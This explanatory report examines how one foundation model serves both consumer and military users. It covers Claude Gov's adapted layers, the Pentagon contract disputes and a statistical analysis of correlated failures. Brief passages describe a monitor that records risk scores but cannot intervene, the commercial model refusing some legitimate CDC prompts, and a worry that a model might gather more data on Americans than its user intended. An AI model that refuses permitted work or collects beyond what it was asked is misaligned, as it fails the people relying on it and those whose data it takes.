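# One foundation model in civilian and military use: shared failures, incidents and safety fixes

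## What do a consumer chatbot and a military system share when they run on one model?

Foundation models are AI models that can handle a wide range of tasks, such as writing, translating, answering questions and producing images. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each run on one. The companies that train these models sell them to the public, to businesses and to armed forces. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Brandi Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) was running commercial models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for its staff. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive,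 Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's military uses.

A student who asks a chatbot to shorten an essay and an analyst who asks one to summarise foreign intelligence may be using the same trained model or two closely related ones. How much the two systems share depends on which parts of the product the supplier changed for the military customer.

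### The layers of a product

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In general training, engineers run huge amounts of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The trained model, before anyone turns it into a product, is called the base model. It answers by drawing each next fragment from a probability distribution rather than looking up a rule. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon, explains that a model can therefore be confidently wrong and can give two different answers to the same question.

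A base model continues whatever text it gets, helpfully or not. Later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. People and other models rate or correct its answers, and training adjusts its weights to make the preferred answers more likely. The model learns to refuse requests mostly at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as legal contracts or radio transcripts in Farsi. The boundary between post-training and fine-tuning is loose in practice, since both change the weights.

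The remaining layers do not change the weights. System instructions are text that a product's operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the model's role and limits. Filters and monitors are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. A filter can block an exchange, while a monitor only records or reports it. The usage policy sets contractual rules for what customers may do with the model. Hosting covers whose computers run the model and on which network.

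Unclassified government networks carry everyday work, some of it sensitive, and usually have controlled connections to the internet. Classified networks carry secrets and are cut off from the public internet. Only people with security clearances can use them, and officials must approve any software that runs on them.

Copying a model's weights also copies whatever training put into them. A filter applies to the copy only if someone installs and runs it, and a usage policy works only if customers follow it or the supplier can catch them when they don't. A supplier that hands a model over to a closed network still influences its behavior through the original training, but may lose control of the filters and the ability to enforce the policy.

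### Claude and Claude Gov

The fullest public description of a military variant (a version adapted for defence or intelligence users from a base model that also serves the public) comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic filed in March 2026. The company sued after a dispute over contract terms ended with the Pentagon designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, compares the commercial model with Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025. The facts are undisputed in the legal sense, but many of the technical ones come from declarations that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut, which are weaker evidence than an independent inspection would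 provide.

The table combines the court's account with the complaint and two Anthropic product pages. The fine-tuning details come from *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025), and the hosting details come from *Responsible AI that meets government needs*. Some layers fall into two columns.

| Layer of Claude Gov | Identical to commercial Claude | Adapted | Separate |
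|---|---|---|---|
| General training | Probably: one common base | | |
| Weights | | Further training changed them; the extent is not public | |
| Post-training | | Fewer refusals on classified material, military operations and threat analysis | |
| Fine-tuning | | | Work on defence documents, key languages and cybersecurity data |
| System instructions (not public) | | | |
| Filters and monitors | | | A monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
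| Usage policy | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Fewer restrictions otherwise | |
| Hosting | Amazon's Bedrock cloud service carries both | | Government and contractor systems that Anthropic cannot reach |

The entry for general training is an inference. In its complaint, Anthropic calls the model on classified networks "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude". Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so this model and the commercial Claude should share a base model, but the court's statement of facts does not link any Claude Gov release to a commercial one.

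The district court identified three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, a practice known as alignment. Software around the model detects, in real time, activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes. Users also agree to the usage policy. Claude Gov has some of these protections in altered form.

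Anthropic states that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but the announcement gives no scores. Models that go through the same tests can still behave differently, and these customers had asked for different behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, also allows for differences between models. It covers "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic concedes that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* interpreted this as an acknowledgement that military applications may use different training documents. That reading is plausible, but the passage names no customer or product.

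The district court found that the model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. This is a single episode, but it shows that the choice of variant can determine whether a government user gets an answer.

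The commercial and military deployments differ most in monitoring. On Claude Gov, a limited monitor scores prompts for risk and records the scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change what the model does. If both models gave the same harmful response to a dangerous request, software might step in on the commercial side. On the military side, the request would at most leave a high score in a log, and someone in the government or at a contractor would have to notice it.

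By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The two bans in the table stayed in place throughout. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

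Before each new Claude model goes into operational military use, cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluate its behaviour on prompts that mimic real tasks. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that evaluation. The government also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials authorised Claude for the highest cloud security levels for unclassified work.

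The consumer chatbot and the military system are mostly hosted separately. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no further role in deployment. The overlap at Amazon may be small, because a cloud company can keep its classified data centres separate from its public ones.

Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. A month after the district court accepted these facts, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of Claude under a broader procurement law. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version,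 and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The two courts hardly disagree about the engineering. The supplier cannot control the release that the Pentagon is running, but it has a great deal of say over the next one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

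The Pentagon is phasing out Claude Gov. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Vincent reported that users of Maven, a military system from the contractor Palantir, had by then tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

Those suppliers may split the layers differently. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates its own filters from the cloud and keeps security-cleared engineers and researchers involved. OpenAI promises not to supply models with the "guardrails off", and it criticises other laboratories for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. If this description is accurate, the row for filters would look quite different for OpenAI, because the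 supplier would still control the software around the model. However, the description is OpenAI's own, from the day after it struck the deal. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the customer, dismissed the promised safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the district court quoted from a press report. Outsiders cannot check either account while the deployment is classified.

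### Three degrees of sharing

"The same model" can mean several things, and one government can have all of them in use at once.

A consumer chatbot and a military system share the most when they run on identical weights. Given the same input and settings, they compute the same probabilities for the next token. Any difference in the result then comes from chance in the sampling, or from the instructions, filters and other software around the model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the same Claude weights as ordinary customers. Some military contractors may also use them, since they supply the government with products that integrate Claude, but the district court did not specify which version each contractor uses.

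Claude Gov is an example of a looser arrangement, in which a variant is tuned from a shared base model. In *Mind the Gap*, a critique of the military use of commercial models, Heidy Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) described commercial laboratories and militaries as already fine-tuning general models on military data. Such a variant starts with everything the base model has learned, including its mistakes, and the extra training overwrites some of it. Testing is needed to find out which faults survive. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", which would put them in this category too, unless the tuning consists only of different instructions and settings around unchanged weights.

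The systems that share the least run on separate models, with no weights in common and only data or methods shared. Their developers may have trained them on much of the same public text, or with the same techniques, so a falsehood that is widespread online can end up in both. The most likely examples are narrow models built for a single military task, which Khlaaf and colleagues consider more effective at that task than general models. They also note that Gospel and Lavender, two AI systems from the war in Gaza, are not foundation models. They are concerned that commercial models learn from personal information about civilians, which is also useful for surveillance and targeting. Keeping the weights separate would not address this concern as long as commercial models kept learning from such data. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that both military systems and personal data may need to be shielded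 from commercial models.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more systems fail from one shared cause. For example, someone with an early flight might set two mains-powered alarm clocks, in case one breaks, but plug both into the same extension lead. If the lead fails overnight, neither clock will ring. The second clock is a good backup only when the fault is in the first clock rather than in the lead they share.

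A consumer chatbot and a military system that run on one base model share any faults in its weights, so both can fail from the same cause. They won't necessarily fail at the same time, because a fault has no effect until some input triggers it. For example, a tendency to misread dates in Farsi documents could mislead an intelligence analyst every week but never affect a student using the chatbot for an essay. How often both systems fail depends on how each one uses the model and on which errors the layers specific to each system catch.

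Using one model for both civilian and military work raises three questions. One is whether the two uses fail together more often than two unrelated systems would. Errors that coincide more often than independence would predict are called correlated errors, and they matter most to anyone who relies on one system to check or back up the other.

An incident on one side can also affect the other, even when the two systems have no error in common. An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour, failure or loss causes harm or nearly does. After the dispute over military contract terms in February 2026, for example, the US Treasury also stopped using Claude.

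Safety fixes, which remove or contain known faults, can be made in the model's weights or in the software around them, and this affects whether they reach the military system. If Anthropic repairs a filter on its commercial service, nothing changes on Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything. If Anthropic instead trains the fault out of the model, the military system benefits only when the Pentagon installs a new release.

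## How did consumer AI models reach military networks, and on what terms?

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy would have kept ChatGPT off military networks. It prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), the company then rewrote the policy page without announcing it. The new version told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave weapons as an example, but it no longer included a general ban on military use.

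OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said at first that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that it hoped to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the new wording emphasised legality over safety, since developing weapons and waging war are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower word "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development.

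### Exceptions and rewritten principles

Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions to it. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* allowed selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorises it. An agency could use the model to uncover secret influence operations or planned sabotage, to fight human trafficking, or to warn of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to head it off. The company explained that governments have missions and legal powers that ordinary customers lack. It still prohibited censorship, disinformation campaigns, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

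Those exceptions grew, and by January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for the general public still forbids breaking into computer systems without authorisation and developing software for targeting, fire control or "battlefield management". A separate clause lets the company tailor its restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

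In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. He argued that a worldwide standard for open models was likely to emerge whatever the United States did, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. The news site SOFX pointed out that the public licence for Llama 3 still banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries, or applications in espionage". Scale AI, a contractor, was already fine-tuning the publicly available weights to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

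In February 2025, Google deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). The passage covered weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google wrote in *Responsible AI* that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition, and that they should build AI that "supports national security".

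Google also committed to considering whether an engagement needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". It did not say which it would prefer, but a company uneasy about weapons work may find it easier to sell the military its existing products than to develop custom ones.

The companies gave similar reasons, which also fit their commercial interests. Within eighteen months of OpenAI's change, the Pentagon was offering contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

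### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Most of what the public knows about their terms comes from more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

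GenAI.mil followed in December 2025. The Pentagon built the platform for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and launched it with a government version of Google's Gemini. After two months it had over a million users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

GenAI.mil was for unclassified work only. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Claude was at the time the only model from the original four suppliers that the Pentagon had also integrated into classified work, through a partnership with Palantir.

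On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring eight companies onto its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, so not all eight are independent sources of models. The agreements cover the Pentagon's two highest levels of cloud security, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had clearance to operate at those levels yet.

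ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT Mil handles planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Department of War promised staff "a familiar commercial experience", with chat, files, projects and custom chatbots that users can set up.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had described the planned product in February as a custom version "supporting all lawful uses". The company also promised that data from the platform would stay in the government's environment and would not train its public models. That would keep military data out of the consumer chatbot, but faults in the commercial base model can still carry over into ChatGPT Mil. Neither announcement specified how much the military product's weights differ from the public product's.

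### "Any lawful use" within 30 days

The phrase "any lawful use" comes from the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, or until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

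Under this term, the Pentagon may use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's ordinary policy forbids it. But the term does not change the model's weights. If an officer asks for help planning a lawful cyber attack, a model trained to refuse such requests from the public may still refuse, even if the contract allows the request.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the memo holds AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, but does not explicitly withdraw the Pentagon's long-standing preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

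Hegseth also ordered the digital and AI office to arrange for the military to get the latest models "within 30 days of public release". This speed is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. He said the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that slows delivery, unless a statute imposes it.

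The memo does not forbid models built only for military use, but the 30-day rule makes them hard to sell. The 30 days run from a model's public release, so on a literal reading, a company whose model is never released to the public cannot score on this criterion. A company that maintained separate civilian and military models would have to repeat general training, the slowest and most expensive stage, to keep the military model level with each commercial release. If it starts from the commercial base model, it only has to adapt and test it. Thirty days is short even for that, which favours suppliers that change little.

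Other parts of the memo add to this pressure. Programme managers must design systems with components they can replace "at commercial velocity", and future funding will depend mainly on how much staff use a tool and how much it helps their missions. Staff are likely to adopt a chatbot more readily if they already use it at home.

"Any lawful use" gives suppliers some reason to make the military version different, because safeguards that suit the public can get in the way of lawful military work. The law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors about this tension in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* and suggested that they might need "a bifurcated product strategy". The cheapest way for a supplier to meet both demands is to keep the commercial base model and change only the later layers, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Gov. The rules therefore favour a common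 base more clearly than they favour identical weights.

In June 2026 President Trump made a similar preference the policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may customise a model or develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations". Trump also gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to close "the capability gap" between the AI the public can use and the AI national security staff can use.

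Practice has been slower than the rules. OpenAI announced its GenAI.mil product on 9 February 2026, and staff received it nearly seven months later. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. The delay shows that a procurement criterion cannot by itself keep the military version as current as the public one. It does not prove the 30-day target unrealistic, because adding a new supplier to a platform takes more work than replacing one release with the next.

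### Two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating before Hegseth's memo. In autumn 2025, they were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language on those two bans.

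Amodei objected to surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but Amodei argued that AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a vast scale. If that is lawful, a contract that permits every lawful use permits it. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

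He accepted that weapons which select and engage targets without a human might one day prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them because he did not think current models were reliable enough. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the models, and wrote that it had not accepted. Better models could remove this objection, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

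The Pentagon argued mainly that a private company should not add its own prohibitions, however sensible, because Congress and the courts decide what is lawful and elected leaders answer for military decisions. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but told him that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

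Michael's more practical worry was that the military might have to wait for Anthropic's approval in the middle of an operation. In a declaration to the district court, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. But the arrangement he described was a way to relax a restriction, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

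The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about surveillance itself than about who should set the limits. OpenAI reported that, in its own negotiations, the Pentagon said it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. If so, Anthropic's ban would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But it would have let a supplier impose a contractual limit that did not depend on the law, which Hegseth's memo had ruled out for every contract.

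Anthropic was by then the only one of the four original suppliers not providing its technology to the Pentagon's new internal network, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened otherwise to either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation that led to the lawsuits.

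### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal to put its models on classified networks the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. Two of these three limits match the restrictions over which Anthropic had just lost its contract.

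The published contract language is weaker than that list suggests. OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing where none of those requires human control. The main difference between the two positions is that Anthropic's ban would have applied regardless of the law.

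OpenAI answered that its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. Its sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but its sentence about human control gives no date. The point soon mattered because in June Trump ordered Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days.

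On 2 March OpenAI published stronger language on surveillance. The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the prohibition extends to personal data the government has bought, including the commercial records Amodei had worried about. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" limit the prohibition, so it does not cover the other risk Anthropic had raised, a model that collects more than its user asked for. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

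OpenAI relied more on engineering than on contract wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field or aboard a vehicle or weapon. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so cloud-only models could not power one. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection. But a weapon with a reliable link could in principle use a model in a data centre, and preventing that would depend on the clause on human control, OpenAI's filters and its cleared staff.

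OpenAI's control of its filters may also conflict with the June memorandum. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter update that blocked more answers could count as a material modification, but the memorandum's public text does not make clear whether it would.

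### What the companies owe the Pentagon

Under the July 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon as well as provide access to their models. They would advise on its AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google would also report on how US adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive test datasets based on military tasks, as well as briefings on missions and threats, partly "to inform development / release of technologies".

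Military needs can influence the companies' public models. The Intercept quotes language from all four contracts about the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's promise not to train public models on GenAI.mil data does not prevent this influence, because a company can learn from a test or a briefing what its next model should do better without training on any military documents. It is not known whether any company has changed a public model in response to military needs.

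The contracts also call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what dangers their future models might pose. The Pentagon reasoned that the companies can see the next wave of models before anyone else. Khlaaf objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own products, and that the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and dwell on speculative dangers. Because the companies know their unreleased models best, their forecasts are worth having but hard for the Pentagon to check without independent testing.

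A contract amendment dated 27 February also obliges OpenAI to provide engineers who work inside the military and help staff install and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. The amendment has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, although the government had not yet handed over their classified-network agreements.

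### Britain

*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) recounts that Meta opened Llama to national security users in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in late 2024, and announces that the offer now extends to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Britain can download the weights, fine-tune them on its own secret data and run the result on classified computers without sending anything to Meta. The announcement's only examples of military work are American, such as a US Army pilot project on equipment repairs, so it establishes that British forces are allowed to use Llama but not that they do. If they do, British and American forces could inherit the same faults from one set of weights that civilian developers also use.

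## How much more likely are both to fail together?

Nuclear engineers have been estimating the danger of shared faults since the 1970s. A reactor has spare pumps and generators so that one breakdown does not leave it without cooling. If each of two pumps fails once in a hundred times that operators need it, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail once in ten thousand times. But a flood in the pump room can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such common-cause failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975.

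Aircraft designers have the same problem. An airliner can fly on one engine, but in January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet soon after it left New York. Software makes the problem worse because copies of a program are identical. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two navigation units running the same program. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because a number was too large for the program to convert, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. Airbus guards against this by controlling the A320 with two types of computer that have different processors and software.

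### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on the danger is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, engineers attribute a share β of a component's failures to common causes, such as vibration, heat or bad maintenance, and the rest to chance. Suppose each of two identical units fails with probability Q. A common cause disables both with probability βQ. Each unit can also fail by itself, with probability (1 − β)Q, and the chance that both do so is the square of that. Adding the two gives:

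Probability that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each unit fails with probability Q = 0.01 and a tenth of those failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), common causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both fail, and coincidence contributes 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 that independent units would give, and common causes account for more than nine tenths of it. They also reduce the benefit of making each unit more reliable. Halving Q would cut joint failures to a quarter if the units were independent, but here it cuts them only to about half.

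The beta-factor model became the usual choice in many industries because IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes it, according to a literature review co-written by Sasikumar Punnekkat of Mälardalen University. But β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare, and even nuclear plants provide little data on them. A study for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, described the data as "extremely sparse", so it compared the estimation methods on simulated failures. Engineers often use a value from similar equipment elsewhere, but there is no comparable public record for language models.

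The model also fits this subject badly. Engineers built it for redundant units, which do the same job so that either can take over from the other. A chatbot is seldom the backup for a military system. If the chatbot makes errors in a student's essay while the military system mistranslates an intercepted message, neither system could have done the other's job. The model also assumes that the units are interchangeable and fail equally often, whereas the two systems do different work and the military one has had extra training. Failures are also harder to notice in a language model, which may go on producing fluent answers after it has failed, whereas operators can usually tell when a pump has stopped.

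### One release, two groups of users

A better starting point is the release, the particular trained version of a model that both sides receive. Some releases are worse than others. Let p_C be the share of civilian tasks that a given release gets wrong, and p_M the share of military tasks. Now pick one task of each kind at random. If the tasks have nothing in common except the release, both fail with probability p_C × p_M. Writing E for the average over all the releases a supplier might produce, the overall chance is:

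E[p_C × p_M] = E[p_C]E[p_M] + Cov(p_C, p_M)

The product on the right is the chance that both fail if they use unrelated models. The covariance, Cov, is positive if releases that fail unusually often in civilian use also tend to fail unusually often in military use, and zero if the two failure rates vary independently.

The covariance is also zero if every release is equally good. A model that always gets 1% of tasks wrong causes no more joint failures on unrelated tasks than two separate models with the same error rate. The extra joint failures come from variation between releases, and especially from the occasional bad one.

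Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of releases carry a defect that raises the failure rate from 1% to 30% in both civilian and military use. Each side's average failure rate is then 2.45%, whether the two share a model or use separate ones.

| | One shared release | Two independent releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate on each side | 2.45% | 2.45% |
| A random civilian task and a random military task both fail | 0.46% | 0.06% |
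| Both sides have a defective release | 5% | 0.25% |
| At least one side has a defective release | 5% | 9.75% |

Sharing a model makes it nearly eight times as likely that both tasks fail, and twenty times as likely that both sides have a defective release. The second comparison probably matters more in practice. When each side handles thousands of tasks a day, some will fail on both sides every day whether or not they share a model. But sharing also makes it more likely that failures become thirty times as common on both sides at once. At such a time, a government might want to fall back on civilian services, or civilians might need help from the armed forces.

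The drawback of separate models is that they almost double the chance that at least one side has a defective release, because two releases can go wrong instead of one. The average total number of failures is the same under both arrangements, so someone who cares only about that total has no reason to prefer either.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field of risk analysis. Starr distinguished individual risk, which analysts now define as one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many. By analogy, sharing a model does not change the risk to each user but raises the risk of one large failure. Starr held that technologists should measure risks and that society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West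 complain that AI companies now make that decision themselves because governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable. Without such a threshold, the formula can show that sharing makes joint failure more likely, but not whether the added risk is unacceptable.

A supplier with one shared model might be able to concentrate its testing and catch more defects, which would make joint failures less likely. In this example, it would have to cut defective releases from one in 20 to about one in 180 to make joint failures as rare as with two separate models.

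When both sides share a release, a failure on one side also makes a failure on the other more likely. In the example, a random military task fails 2.45% of the time. If a random civilian task on the same release has failed, the release is more likely to be defective, and the military task's chance of failing rises to about 19%. With independent releases, it would stay at 2.45%. The real values behind these figures are not public, and a milder or rarer defect would shrink every gap in the table.

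### Same input, same release, same moment

"Failing together" can mean that both systems give a wrong answer to the same input, that both run a release with the same fault, or that both break down at the same time. Sharing a model affects each of these to a different degree.

Errors overlap most when both systems get the same input, as when an analyst runs a foreign-language document through a public chatbot to check the military system's translation. The chatbot then serves as a backup, and as with redundant pumps, a backup helps less the more often both fail together. If both systems run identical weights with the same instructions, their translations differ only through random sampling, so the second adds almost nothing as a check.

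*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this overlap for models that are related but not identical. The study gave 15 models with public weights the same true and false claims, used simple classifiers to read their judgements from their internal activity, and counted how often both members of a pair accepted a false claim. Its formula, like the one for releases, adds a correlation term to the product of the two error rates. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were unrelated and 5% if their errors overlapped completely. For pairs from one family, meaning a series of related models, the correlation averaged 0.36 or 0.42, depending on the classifier. At a correlation of 0.36, the two models in this example would both be wrong on about 2.9% of false claims, almost six times the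 figure for unrelated errors.

A public model and a variant tuned from it may overlap more than that, since models in one family are often trained separately at different sizes, while the variant starts from the public model itself. But models from different companies also share errors, so not all of the overlap comes from a common origin. Gorbett and colleagues also found that correlation accounted for only about half of the false claims that both models accepted. The rest followed from how often each model was wrong, so a more accurate model reduces joint errors even if its mistakes remain just as correlated.

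When civilian and military users run the same release on different inputs, their failures are less strongly correlated. In the invented example, the correlation is only 0.17, even though the weights are identical and the defect is drastic. It would be lower still for a defect that affects only some kinds of work.

Adapting the model for military use further weakens the link between civilian and military failures. If the extra training for the military version removes the defect from half of the defective releases, the chance that both tasks fail drops from 0.46% to 0.24%. The extra training can also introduce new faults, which would make the military system worse but would not add to the faults the two systems share.

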